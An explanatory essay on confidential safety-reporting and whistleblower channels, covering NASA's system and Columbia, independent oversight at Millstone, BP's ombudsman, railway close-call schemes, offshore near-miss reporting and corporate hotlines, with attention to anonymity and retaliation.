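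Re-identification is probably a bigger risk than a leak. NASA asks reporters which building and room the hazard is in, and whether they have told anyone else about it. A worker who first complained to a supervisor, as NASA encourages, will be an obvious suspect when headquarters starts asking about the same hazard. An internal NASA procedure forbids using a report "directly or indirectly to identify any reporter", but a supervisor can guess who filed it without reading it.

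The system gets little use. In Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, NASA estimates that it will receive 75 reports a year. This estimate is a poor guide to the true total because it is a forecast made for a paperwork review and leaves out civil servants. Earlier figures were lower. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Contracting Issues Associated With the NASA Safety Reporting System* (2002) criticised a contract under which NASA had paid more than $9,500 a month for nearly three years to process one or two reports a month, or at least $4,750 a report. The office suggested that the aviation scheme or an agency hotline might handle the reports for less.

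Few reports could mean that local channels were resolving most hazards, or that people did not know about the system or did not trust it. The next shuttle accident made the first explanation harder to believe.

### Columbia and the limits of anonymity

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Engineers assessing the strike wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but the programme's managers thought these were unnecessary because they regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

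The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how hard it was for dissenting opinions to rise through NASA, despite a reporting system that "supposedly encourages the airing of opinions". The board mentions the system only in passing, while comparing NASA with the Navy's reactor programme, whose leaders seek out minority views, and does not evaluate it. But its account of the flight suggests that anonymity would have helped the engineers little, because their managers already knew what the engineers wanted and disagreed with them. Columbia was also in space for only 16 days, which left little time for a report to arrive by post and lead to an investigation.

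The engineers needed someone with the authority to overrule the shuttle programme, and NASA's safety offices were in a poor position to do that because the programme bought its safety services from them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "programs sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". It also cited a 2002 task force that had warned of mechanisms that might compromise workers' anonymity when they reported safety concerns.

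### Why the regulator stepped in at Millstone

The Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at Millstone, in Waterford, Connecticut. By the end of March 1996 it had shut down all three, one for refuelling and two because of problems with safety equipment. In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, put them in a category of plants that needed its permission to restart.

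An NRC team reviewed ten years of complaints at Millstone and found repeated discrimination against employees who raised concerns. The NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, which the team took as a sign that the company's own complaints programme was not working. Employees believed that managers who retaliated went unpunished. In January 1996, the company's own reviewers also found that management tended to punish people for raising safety concerns rather than reward them. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, told the NRC's commissioners that company managers had recognised these problems as early as August 1991.

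The NRC decided that another internal review was not enough. In October 1996 it issued the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996). Before restarting any reactor, the company had to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan. The terms for the overseer were strict:

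- The company proposed a candidate, but the NRC had to approve it, and then approve its plan of work.
- Nobody on the team could have had any direct involvement in the activities they would be overseeing.
- The team could go anywhere on the site once it had met the NRC's access requirements.
- It had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter, and the company had to answer each recommendation.
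- The oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the original problems.

The overseer's main job was to watch how the company treated complaints. If a worker brought it a safety concern, the overseer first had to encourage the worker to go to the company, then to the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseer took the report and sent it to the NRC. It had to keep the worker's name from anyone without a need to know, but the NRC specified in a footnote that the overseer could not withhold names from the NRC. Reports were therefore at best confidential, not anonymous, and a worker who distrusted the NRC gained nothing by going through the overseer. Some workers may well have distrusted the NRC, since the ten-year review had also covered its handling of complaints from Millstone.

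### What Little Harbor measured

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants. The NRC read the team's CVs, interviewed each member by telephone, and asked both firms to certify under oath that Little Harbor and its staff did not depend financially on the company. The team leader had held a similar oversight role at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and another member was a lawyer who specialised in wrongful dismissal. The NRC approved Little Harbor's plan of work in July 1997, almost nine months after the order.

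Little Harbor tried to measure whether people at Millstone felt able to raise problems. It interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998, chosen to represent every department. It asked whether they would report a concern, whether they expected the company to handle it properly, and about the general working environment. It combined the answers with reviews of case files and its own observations to grade the plant on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. The grades ran from red, for a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow to green, for world class. A grade below the middle yellow was too low for a restart.

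In July 1997, early in its work, Little Harbor reported that the company's employee concerns programme, the in-house office that took complaints, was not following its own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in it. That summer the company disciplined people connected with its training department, which led to allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contract workers in the group responsible for motor-operated valves. Little Harbor investigated both episodes and wrote formal reports.

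The company reversed its action against the two contractors. It also created a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary measures, from written reprimands to dismissals, before they took effect. This reduces *r*, the chance of retaliation after the employer has identified someone. Neither NASA's contractor nor a vendor that only answers a hotline can do much to reduce it. But in these episodes, having an overseer on site with full access did not stop managers from punishing people.

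Workers did bring more problems to the company. These are Callan's figures, with percentages calculated from them:

| Year | Concerns raised with the company | Found true so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 96 | 53 | 55% |
| 1997 | 199 | 109 | 55% |

The number of reports doubled while the share found true stayed the same, which suggests that workers had been holding back real concerns. If the extra reports had been mostly trivial or mistaken, that share should have fallen. However, the company judged these cases itself, and it had increased the programme's staff from three or four people to about 25, so it also had more capacity to find problems.

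Complaints to the company rose, but allegations to the NRC did not fall. There were 71 in 1996 and 74 in 1997, the most for any American nuclear site that year. Callan thought this was not in itself a sign of failure, because managers were urging people to speak up. That is plausible, but it makes the count a poor measure, because a rise in complaints can mean either that trust is improving or that the plant is getting worse.

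### How the oversight ended

In April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company acceptable for a restart. By then the company had answered all but four of Little Harbor's roughly 111 recommendations. Little Harbor was fully satisfied with 43 of the answers, wanted to keep monitoring the action on 24, and was still evaluating 40, more than a third of the total. In June the NRC allowed one reactor to restart on condition that Little Harbor stayed, but said the oversight should end as soon as feasible.

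In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) recommended closing the order. The company had kept up its improvements for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor, and an overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns. But Travers described "some fragility" in the programmes and advised further inspections. The NRC still had an enforcement case pending over possible retaliation in the valve group and did not expect to issue a decision until the commissioners had dealt with the order. In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, Diaz (1999) agreed that the company had shown sustained improvement.

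### BP hires a judge

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the next year the company's pipelines spilled oil in Alaska. Critics accused BP of ignoring reports of corrosion there. Workers had reason to be careful about making such reports. According to ProPublica's *BP to Shutter Safety Watchdog* (2010), a 2004 inquiry had found a "climate of perceived intimidation and threatened retaliation" at BP's Alaskan operation.

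BP appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, as its ombudsman in 2006. Beard (2006) reported in *BP gets an ombudsman* that Sporkin would have a staff of two to run a 24-hour call centre for BP's US workers. BP paid for the office under a contract it could choose not to renew. Workers could speak in confidence to someone outside the company, who could then start an investigation.

Sporkin investigated a claim, relayed by the longtime industry critic Chuck Hamel, that a BP employee had replaced anti-corrosion chemicals with water. Petroleum News' *Former federal judge to investigate maintenance allegations against BP* (2007) describes the team of engineers and lawyers he assembled. When workers worried that budget cuts planned for 2010 would make Alaska's oilfields less safe, Sporkin's office raised the concern with BP, which began a close review of the budget.

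By February 2010 the office had registered 202 concerns, according to a letter from Sporkin that the news site Truthout obtained. More than half came from Alaska. AP's *BP considers ending whistleblower program* reported that 35 of the 112 Alaskan complaints were about retaliation, the largest category. Sporkin, whom BP had hired, wrote that retaliation was a particular problem among the company's contractors and that some of them had resisted giving his office information.

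BP and the office do not seem to have published an overall substantiation rate. A letter from the BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) to Kenneth Abbott, a contractor who had worked on BP's Atlantis platform in the Gulf of Mexico, gives a rare view of one case. Abbott said that the project was not following its own execution plan and that its engineering documents were not in order. The office substantiated the complaint about the plan. It found that others had raised the problem with the documents before Abbott arrived, and that his complaints had not changed BP's schedule for dealing with it. It also concluded that his contract had run out after six months and that his complaints had not caused any action against him.

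Abbott disputed some of this, but he could not check it against the investigators' report because the office gave people who complained a detailed briefing and never the report. The office had made recommendations to BP and did not yet know whether BP had acted on any of them. At Millstone, by contrast, the company had to respond to every recommendation, and Little Harbor discussed its findings with the company and the NRC at about a dozen public meetings.

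Other cases point to the same weaknesses. A senior employee wrote anonymously to the ombudsman with fears of a catastrophic spill from the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and the pipeline's operator, Alyeska, hired two outside lawyers to investigate. Their harsh account of its chief executive became public because someone gave it to the press, according to Truthout's *BP Executive Turned Alyeska Pipeline Into Deeply Distressed Company*. In 2006 Billie Garde, who became Sporkin's deputy, and a fellow investigator substantiated a worker's claim of retaliation. Truthout later quoted the other investigator as saying that the oil industry had blacklisted the man and that he had been out of work since 2007. Investigators can confirm a worker's claim without being able to protect the worker, especially across an industry in which BP is only one employer.

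### Why BP closed the office

Griffin and Fitzpatrick (2010) reported in July, in *BP plans to get rid of safety watchdog, sources say*, that BP had been trying to close Sporkin's office, citing people close to the office and a leading congressman. One of Sporkin's staff told them, "I'm surprised we're still here." By October, ProPublica was reporting that BP would close the office even though employees were raising more concerns.

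BP said the office was temporary. A spokesman told AP that it would stay open until the company considered its internal processes "sufficiently robust", and BP talked of bringing the work in-house. Glenn Trimmer, a union leader at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, said workers were afraid to use BP's internal system, Open Talk, and wanted the ombudsman to stay. Hamel, who was unhappy with how the office had handled one of his complaints, did not think closing it would make any difference.

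BP itself judged that its channels had improved, quite possibly sincerely, and the workers' opinion of those channels had no formal weight. At Millstone, by contrast, the NRC compared the company's claims with interviews, case files and surveys before it recommended ending the oversight.

### When the employer pays

The three arrangements differ less in who paid than in what the payer could control.

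| | NASA's contractor | Little Harbor at Millstone | BP's ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | NASA | The company, with NRC approval | BP |
| Paid by | NASA | The company | BP |
| Access | Reads reports; NASA investigates | Whole site | Could investigate; some contractors resisted |
| Publication | Only a general status for each case | Findings to the regulator, with public meetings | Reports not given to complainants |
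| Protection | Hides names from NASA | Investigates retaliation; the NRC can delay restart | Investigates and recommends |

An overseer paid by the employer has a reason to go easy on it. The Millstone design dealt with this by limiting the company's control. The company could not pick a friendly firm without the NRC's agreement, or soften a report before the NRC saw it. It could not end the oversight by dismissing Little Harbor, because the order would still have been in force. Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working for the company's parent group for 12 months after the order closed, so that it would not write flattering reports in the hope of future business.

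Little Harbor's conduct suggests that this mostly worked. It criticised the company's complaints office in public, investigated retaliation and kept dozens of recommendations open. Travers called it "appropriately independent and critical". That endorsement has some value as evidence, because NRC staff had examined 18 of the company's case files themselves and reached conclusions similar to Little Harbor's. But the NRC had also relied considerably on Little Harbor's work, so its opinion was not fully independent.

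As the oversight drew to a close, the company asked to change the contract so that it could keep hiring Little Harbor for periodic assessments despite the ban on future work, and the NRC's staff did not object. This was a reasonable decision for Millstone, since local residents and officials had asked for Little Harbor to stay in some capacity, but it sets a bad precedent. If consultants expect a regulator to lift such a ban when the client is pleased with them, the ban no longer removes the reason to please the client.

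The NRC's approval of the overseer was probably less important than its control over when the oversight ended. Sporkin was a former federal judge whom a regulator might well have approved, but BP could wait for his contract to expire. The Millstone company had three idle reactors and needed the NRC's permission to run them, so it had a strong reason to cooperate with Little Harbor. Few regulators have that much power over an employer, and those that do may be slow to use it. The NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone for a decade, but it ordered outside oversight of how the company treated its workers only after all three reactors had shut down.

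## Railways and offshore drilling from 1996: protecting reporters from their employer

A train driver who passes a red signal usually has more to fear from the railway than from the regulator, because the railway decides whether to suspend or dismiss the driver. Copying NASA's scheme for pilots would not help much, since that scheme does not bind the employer. British railways responded by keeping the driver's name from the employer. An American scheme went further by having employers promise not to punish people who report.

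American law gives railways an extra reason to blame their workers. Since 1908, railway workers hurt on the job have had to sue for damages instead of claiming no-fault compensation, and they win only if they prove the railway was negligent. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, explain that this gives each side a financial reason to blame the other and discourages frank talk about why an accident happened. The heads of OSHA and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, once wrote jointly to the largest freight railways about pressure on injured workers. According to the locomotive engineers' union BLET, the letter described a supervisor who told an injured employee to give up days off or medication that a doctor had ordered, and threatened to discipline the employee for refusing.

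### Britain hides the driver's name

ScotRail, which ran Scotland's passenger trains, began studying human error after a crash at Greenock in 1994. The journalist Wojtas noted that its staff were reluctant to put safety problems on record because reporting was tied to discipline. In 1996 ScotRail invited a team from the University of Strathclyde to set up the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS).

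The researchers removed drivers' names and replaced locations with a code that only two members of the team knew, because on a quiet line the location alone could identify the driver. They kept the database on a computer with no network connection and locked the data in a safe every night. Their leader, the psychologist John Davies, told Times Higher Education that management received the data "in such a way that no disciplinary action is possible".

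In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. According to CIRAS's *Key Messages* (2017), a review found that the industry's internal channels had not resolved concerns about trains passing red signals. The government then made the whole mainline network join CIRAS. *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System*, an early account of the national scheme, describes three regional centres run by outside contractors: Strathclyde in the north, the engineering firm W S Atkins in the middle and the defence research company QinetiQ in the south. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the crash, supported CIRAS but hoped that the industry's culture would one day make it unnecessary.

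CIRAS now belongs to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body whose chief executive, Phillips, is also a CIRAS director. CIRAS's member companies fund it, and it has expanded to London Underground and London's bus operators. No single member can close it by letting a contract lapse, as BP did with its ombudsman, but the members together still control its funding.

A worker phones or writes to CIRAS, whose staff discuss the concern, write it up without identifying details and send it to the company responsible. The company replies through CIRAS, so the worker gets an answer without revealing their name to the company. An anonymous caller to OSHA cannot count on a reply. The company responsible need not be the worker's employer, which is useful on a railway, where contractors and train operators share tracks but have no access to each other's reporting channels.

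CIRAS received 2,228 reports between 2008 and 2012. About 45 percent led to tangible safety improvements, and about 33 percent contained important safety information that was new to the company. These figures come from REF's *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, which rewards universities for showing that their work had an effect. If the figures are right, at least about 12 percent of reports led to an improvement even though they gave the company no important new safety information. Companies may have fixed problems they already knew about because they had to answer a letter from an outside body.

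In *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting*, Langer, Miles and Morris (2017) argue on behalf of CIRAS that it has made the railway safer, but they admit they cannot say with any certainty how many accidents it has prevented. CIRAS also has the same gap as NASA's aviation scheme, because the company can still discipline a driver whose mistake it discovers another way.

### The American agreement binds the railway

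The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, known as C3RS, is meant to close that gap. The FRA held a workshop on the idea in 2003, and unions, railways and officials then spent two years negotiating a model agreement. No railway was willing to try it until 2007, when Union Pacific joined at North Platte, Nebraska, which has the largest rail yard in the country. Canadian Pacific's Chicago territory followed in 2008, the commuter railway New Jersey Transit in 2009 and Amtrak in 2011.

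Each railway signs an agreement with its unions and the FRA that lists the events workers can report without being disciplined. FRA rules require a railway to withdraw an engineer's or conductor's certificate after certain violations. The FRA waives those rules for reported events, so that it cannot fine the railway for leaving the certificate in place.

What protects a worker depends on whether the railway already knows about the event:

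- If an engineer speeds or nearly hits a vehicle and nobody notices, the engineer reports only to the intermediary, and the railway never learns the name.
- If a crew damages a switch or has a minor derailment, the railway will know who was on the train. The crew member must tell a manager without undue delay and also file a report. The railway then agrees not to impose discipline.
- The agreement does not protect crimes, or known events that involve an injury or enough damage to require a report to the FRA.

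Secrecy lowers *q*, the chance of identification, and the agreement lowers *r*, the chance of retaliation.

NASA now receives the reports and removes identifying details, much as it does with pilots' reports. It then sends each report to a peer review team at the railway involved, made up of union members, managers and an FRA inspector who may not discuss the details outside the team. The team keeps asking why the event happened until it finds causes the railway can address. It can make small changes with local managers, but senior managers decide on expensive ones. Fixes during the trial programmes included reformatting a bulletin that crews found hard to read, putting reflective markers on switches and moving a rubbish container because the truck that emptied it blocked a track.

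Congress's auditor, GAO, counted 23 participating railways in August 2022. In September 2025, NASA estimated that it would receive about 4,000 railway reports a year and that processing them would cost about $3 million, or $750 each. The aviation scheme spends far less per report, but NASA once spent far more, at least $4,750, on each report from its own staff.

### What the pilots achieved

The FRA paid for an evaluation that followed each of the four pilots for about five years. Ranney and colleagues compared derailments before and after the scheme began, interviewed staff and surveyed them about safety. Sites 1 and 4 also supplied figures from places the scheme did not cover, which makes their results easier to interpret.

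| Pilot | Derailments counted | Change | Comparison | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Caused by human error, per car moved | −41% | No change at a similar location | Left |
| Site 2 | Caused by damaged switches | −30% in months of high use | None, but adjusted for snow | Stayed |
| Site 3 | All in the yards | −20%, not statistically significant | None | Stayed |
| Site 4 | All | −32% | −40% in the rest of the region | Left |

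(The railways asked the evaluators to disguise them. But the evaluation also reveals that both freight railways left and both passenger railways stayed, so Sites 1 and 4 must be Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific in some order. De-identification is hard even for specialists.)

Site 1 provides the best evidence that the scheme works. At Site 4, derailments fell by about a third for reasons unrelated to the scheme, so the results at the other sites may also have other causes. Without the regional figures, Site 4 would have looked more successful than Site 3, which had no comparison. Site 2's result depends on the definition of high use chosen by the evaluators, who counted any month in which at least one worker reported a damaged switch. They based this definition on what staff had told them about why derailments fell.

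The staff's explanation is persuasive, though. When a train runs through a switch set for the other track, it damages the switch. Crews at Site 2 used to try to repair the switch themselves to hide the damage, and a later train could derail on the bad repair. Under the agreement they could call a supervisor, who sent someone qualified. When the reports of damaged switches stopped, derailments went back up to about their old level. In this case the promise not to punish crews prevented accidents directly, before a committee had analysed the reports.

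Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39 percent, which the evaluators estimated had avoided $890,000 in costs. Injuries fell by 18 percent at Site 2 in periods when its review team was active. The evaluation found no measurable effect on injuries elsewhere, and few of the reports had been about injuries.

Workers at Site 4 reported most often, filing about 3.1 reports a month for every 100 eligible workers, compared with about 0.5 to 1.4 at the other sites. Many of Site 4's reports had too little detail to be useful, and some workers seemed to file mainly to escape discipline. Managers disciplined several people who had reported, one of whom lost six months of work. Workers then trusted the scheme less and put even less detail in their reports. When the pilot ended, the railway wanted to protect a worker only if every member of the crew filed a report. Local union officials agreed, but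 the national unions did not, and the railway withdrew.

### Problems after the pilots

Many more railways joined after the pilots, mostly passenger lines and small operators. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, could not show that joining had made them safer. Accident rates were sometimes lower at participating railways than at others, but not consistently, and the comparison could not rule out other causes. Of the 232 fixes prompted by reports that the evaluators classified, about 71 percent changed procedures, training, signs or paperwork, and only 16 percent changed equipment or physical design.

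Secrecy slows the scheme down. NASA holds every report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily match it to a particular shift, and processing can take up to 90 days. NASA can warn a railway about an urgent hazard sooner, but even this may take five days. Its analysts reach only 50 to 60 percent of the railway workers they try to call back, compared with about 70 percent of pilots in 1979. Workers may not answer because they don't recognise the number.

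At very small railways, managers can often guess who wrote a report from the time of day or the kind of job involved. The Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Demonstration with SLSI Serving in the Role of the Peer Review* (2024) describes a remedy the agency has been testing. The Short Line Safety Institute, an outside body, analyses reports from several small railways and sends the results to all of them in a newsletter. This hides the reporter better, but the people who could fix the hazard no longer take part in the analysis.

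New technology is also making the promise of secrecy less useful. Positive train control, a system that can automatically stop or slow a train, reveals speeding that a railway would once have missed. An engineer who would have relied on secrecy now needs the promise not to punish. Some agreements did not yet account for this change, and workers reported events they thought were covered, but the review team decided they were not, which left the workers open to discipline.

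### The large railways hold back

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Pete Buttigieg, the transportation secretary, called on the largest freight railways to join C3RS, and on March 2 all of them pledged to do so, according to BLET.

By August the railways had stalled over discipline. Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023) quoted Ian Jefferies, the head of their trade association, on what he called a "known event", a violation that the railway has already found on its own but that the employee then reports and so avoids discipline. FreightWaves' *Rail trade group says federal safety hotline could be misused* reported that the association was particularly worried about employees who would do this repeatedly. The railways also thought their own hotlines were good enough, but the unions replied that workers were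 reluctant to use them.

Norfolk Southern broke with the other large freight railways in January 2024 by agreeing to protect members of two unions in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke. Its chief executive told Fortune (2024) that he hoped to set an example. The US Department of Transportation pointed out that every other large freight railway had made the same pledge and none had kept it. By early 2025 the six companies had three pilots between them, covering a small part of the workforce.

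The FRA had meanwhile convened railways, unions and others to negotiate terms for the whole industry. After nearly two years it declared an impasse and disbanded the group. Mathews (2025), in *Confidential Reporting*, dates this to March 2025, while BLET says the FRA disbanded its working groups on the scheme in mid-August. Mathews, who runs a passengers' association and belonged to the group, blamed the railways in a bitter account that gives only one side. He wrote that they kept talking about "repeat offenders" but could not name one who had used confidential reporting to escape legitimate discipline. He also wrote that when the FAA spent a day presenting its own data on confidential reporting, he saw some of the railways' representatives looking at Facebook.

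Writing for the rail union SMART in January, Cassity (2026) accused the railways of retracting their commitment and demanding concessions that would let them continue with heavy-handed discipline. The remaining pilots seem unlikely to lead to a larger programme. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), published in July, studied one at an unnamed large freight railway, though the pilot's three terminals and two unions match Norfolk Southern's. Workers doubted that the scheme would keep their names secret or protect them from discipline. The railway had planned the pilot for 12 months, the same length as earlier safety initiatives that it had started and then dropped, but later extended it to about 18. The scheme's future there was still undecided.

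### Do careless workers escape?

The railways' objection is strongest when they have discovered the violation themselves. If a recorder shows that an engineer was speeding, the engineer's report may help explain the event but does not reveal it. Someone who speeds every month and files a form each time benefits from the scheme and gives little in return. Experience at Site 4 suggests that some workers will use a scheme this way, and managers there had reason to be annoyed.

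Evidence that this makes railways more dangerous is harder to find. At Site 4, where the problem was worst, derailments caused by human error fell by 41 percent, about the same as the 39 percent fall in the rest of the region. The counts were small, falling from about four a year to two, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of harm.

The objection also applies to fewer reports than it seems to. At the three pilots with data, the railway knew the reporter's identity in 44 percent of cases. In those cases, which include the switches at Site 2, the worker had also told the railway directly, often about damage that managers might not have found in time. If a railway removed protection for every event it knew about, crews would have a reason to go back to repairing switches in secret.

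Under the aviation scheme that the unions hold up as a model, pilots cannot count on the FAA's waiver twice within five years. As a compromise, a railway could set a similar limit for violations it detects itself and keep full protection for anything a worker brings to its attention. This would not require breaking anyone's confidentiality, because the railway already knows who was driving. Mathews says the group's proposals included safeguards against abuse, so the railways may have turned down something like this. The rule would have to be very clear, because a worker who misjudged it would lose pay and tell the other workers at the terminal.

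### Secrecy by law

An agreement lasts only as long as the parties want it to. A law can make secrecy harder to withdraw, and the first three railway pilots had one. Their reports went to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistics agency, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002. An agency that collects information under this law can use it only for statistical purposes. It may not release anything that identifies the source for any other use, including regulation and law enforcement, unless the source consents. An official who knowingly does so faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. (Congress passed a separate secrecy law in 2005 for reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations.)

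The same bureau runs SafeOCS, which collects near-miss reports from oil and gas operations on the outer continental shelf (OCS), the seabed under federal control. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates drilling there, sponsors the scheme. The US government created this regulator after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Workers and companies can both report to SafeOCS, and companies must also report failures of certain safety equipment, such as the blowout preventers that seal a well in an emergency. The statistics bureau analyses the reports and publishes combined results, but it cannot give the regulator any report that identifies its sender.

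This protects the company as well as the worker. An employer has less reason to discourage a report that the regulator cannot use to issue a fine. But the law does nothing about *r*, and on a rig with a small crew the employer may easily guess who reported.

This secrecy makes it harder for the regulator to act on individual rigs. If the published results show that a type of valve keeps failing, inspectors can warn the whole industry, but they cannot ask the statistics bureau which rigs had the failures and have to find those rigs themselves. That is a reasonable limitation when the aim is to learn about a common fault, but a serious drawback if a single rig is about to have a blowout.

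Because the law protected the data from the railway pilots, the statistics bureau could keep the original reports and leave some location details in the versions that review teams saw. The precautions were awkward, however. Each pilot kept its data in a secure room, and its review team mailed a laptop to the bureau and back every month to collect new reports. NASA considered using the same law when it took over, but decided that the law would restrict the sharing of safety information too much. It also doubted that voluntary reports counted as statistical data.

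The FRA moved all the railways to NASA anyway, and planned to put their de-identified reports in a database for the whole industry. Site 1, where derailments had fallen the most, left the scheme because it did not believe this would keep its workers or the railway itself anonymous.

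## Company hotlines from 2002: vendors paid by the employer

Employees of listed American companies can usually report misconduct through a telephone line or web page that a private vendor runs for their employer. The vendor sends each report to the company, leaving out the worker's name if asked. The company pays the vendor, decides whether to investigate, and judges whether the worker was right.

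### From accounting fraud to faulty forklifts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to set up a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these concerns confidentially and anonymously. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put this into effect by requiring stock exchanges to impose it on the companies they list. The rules do not mandate specific procedures, according to *SEC Issues Final Rules on Listed Company Audit Committee Standards* by the law firm Faegre Drinker, so each company can design its own.

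Section 301 does not cover dangerous machinery or harassment, but companies had other reasons to accept complaints on any subject. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) explains that federal prosecutors consider whether a company has a hotline when deciding whether to charge it. A company with an effective compliance programme, including a hotline, may have its fine cut by as much as 95 percent. A hotline can also help a company argue in a harassment suit that it took reasonable care.

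Answering calls day and night is expensive for a single company but much cheaper for a vendor with many clients. Outside vendors ran more than 90 percent of the telephone hotlines in Soltes's sample of about 250 large companies. Two vendors, NAVEX and Convercent, ran the web pages for more than 90 percent of the companies. These pages often differed only in the logo and introductory message.

Few hotline reports now concern accounting, and most are about how people treat each other at work. NAVEX's clients received 2.37 million reports in 2025, according to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). Of these, 2.3 percent concerned accounting and 6.8 percent concerned health and safety. That is very roughly 160,000 health and safety reports, more than NASA usually gets from American aviation in a year.

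### How a vendor handles a report

Suppose a warehouse worker notices that a forklift has bad brakes and that her supervisor keeps sending it out. She finds the hotline in her company's code of conduct, which the big American stock exchanges require listed companies to publish. If she calls, an operator types up her account and reads it back to her. If she uses the web page, a form asks where and when the problem happened, how often, how serious it is and who else knows about it. Her answers will help the company find the forklift, but they may also help it identify her.

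A worker can give her name or stay anonymous. Either way, the vendor gives her a case number and a PIN, then sends the report to the part of the company that handles the subject, such as the safety department, human resources, internal audit or the company's lawyers. If she reports a problem with a forklift and the safety manager wants to know which one, he posts a question on the vendor's system. She can log in with her PIN and answer without saying who she is.

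Follow-up through the hotline serves the same purpose as NASA's callback, but it can continue for as long as the case is open, while NASA can no longer contact a pilot once it returns the identification strip. However, the hotline relies on the worker to check back, whereas NASA's analysts phone the pilot. According to NAVEX, reporters returned to 31 percent of anonymous reports at the median organisation in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 percent.

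The company then closes the case, with or without investigating. The median case took 28 days to close in 2025, a week longer than in 2024. The worker may learn little about the outcome, because companies worry about privacy and lawsuits. Several told Soltes they would not share what they did about a complaint. A worker who reported an unsafe forklift can at least see whether it is still in use.

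### What the employer still controls

The vendor mostly records reports. Soltes found that the companies themselves seemed to do most of the investigating. A hotline vendor normally reports only to its client, whereas Little Harbor also reported to a regulator at Millstone.

A hotline can work properly while the company ignores the reports. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. Callers reported the same theft scheme at least seven times over two years. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

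The company also controls whether workers hear about the hotline. Researchers who had talked to compliance officers said in an article published by NAVEX Global (2018) that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists. When critics accused 21st Century Fox of ignoring the conduct of a television host, it replied that no employee had complained through its hotline. People familiar with the company said that nobody there had talked about having one. Fox said the hotline was more than a decade old but that the company had only recently started to "highlight" it.

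Some companies are legally required to offer workers anonymity but discourage them from using it. In Soltes's sample, 33 companies (13 percent) did this in their codes of conduct, for example by warning that they might be unable to investigate an anonymous report thoroughly. They may well have meant this as practical advice, but it was more likely at companies with a higher predicted risk of weak financial controls and at those with a larger number of recent regulatory violations. The estimated chance rose from 10 percent for a company with one violation to 17 percent for one with three.

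For a worker who stays anonymous, the hotline lowers *q*, the chance that the employer identifies her. It doesn't change *r*, the chance that the employer retaliates if it identifies her, and *p*, the chance that the problem is fixed, depends on the employer.

### Trial reports to 250 companies

In 2017 Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested whether hotlines work as companies describe them. He published the results as Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, and the 2018 version gives the details. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed ones, and wrote to nearly all of them with four made-up concerns, spread over two months in random order:

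- A city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and might later vote on the company's planning applications.
- Someone was holding back invoices, perhaps to make the accounts look better.
- A photograph showed a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gave a client's account to employees who drank with the client, which put an employee who abstained for religious reasons at a disadvantage.

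Soltes had planned to phone in some of these reports, but operators varied so much in how well they recorded them that he used only web forms and email. One company's line cut him off after 11 minutes. When he called again, it cut him off after 13, while the operator was looking for a PIN.

A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a dead telephone line, a broken link or an email address that bounced. Two companies misunderstood anonymity. At one, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. The other accepted anonymous emails only from company email accounts. Soltes could not test 19 companies, some of which kept their contact details behind a staff login, so he thinks the true share with obstacles is probably higher.

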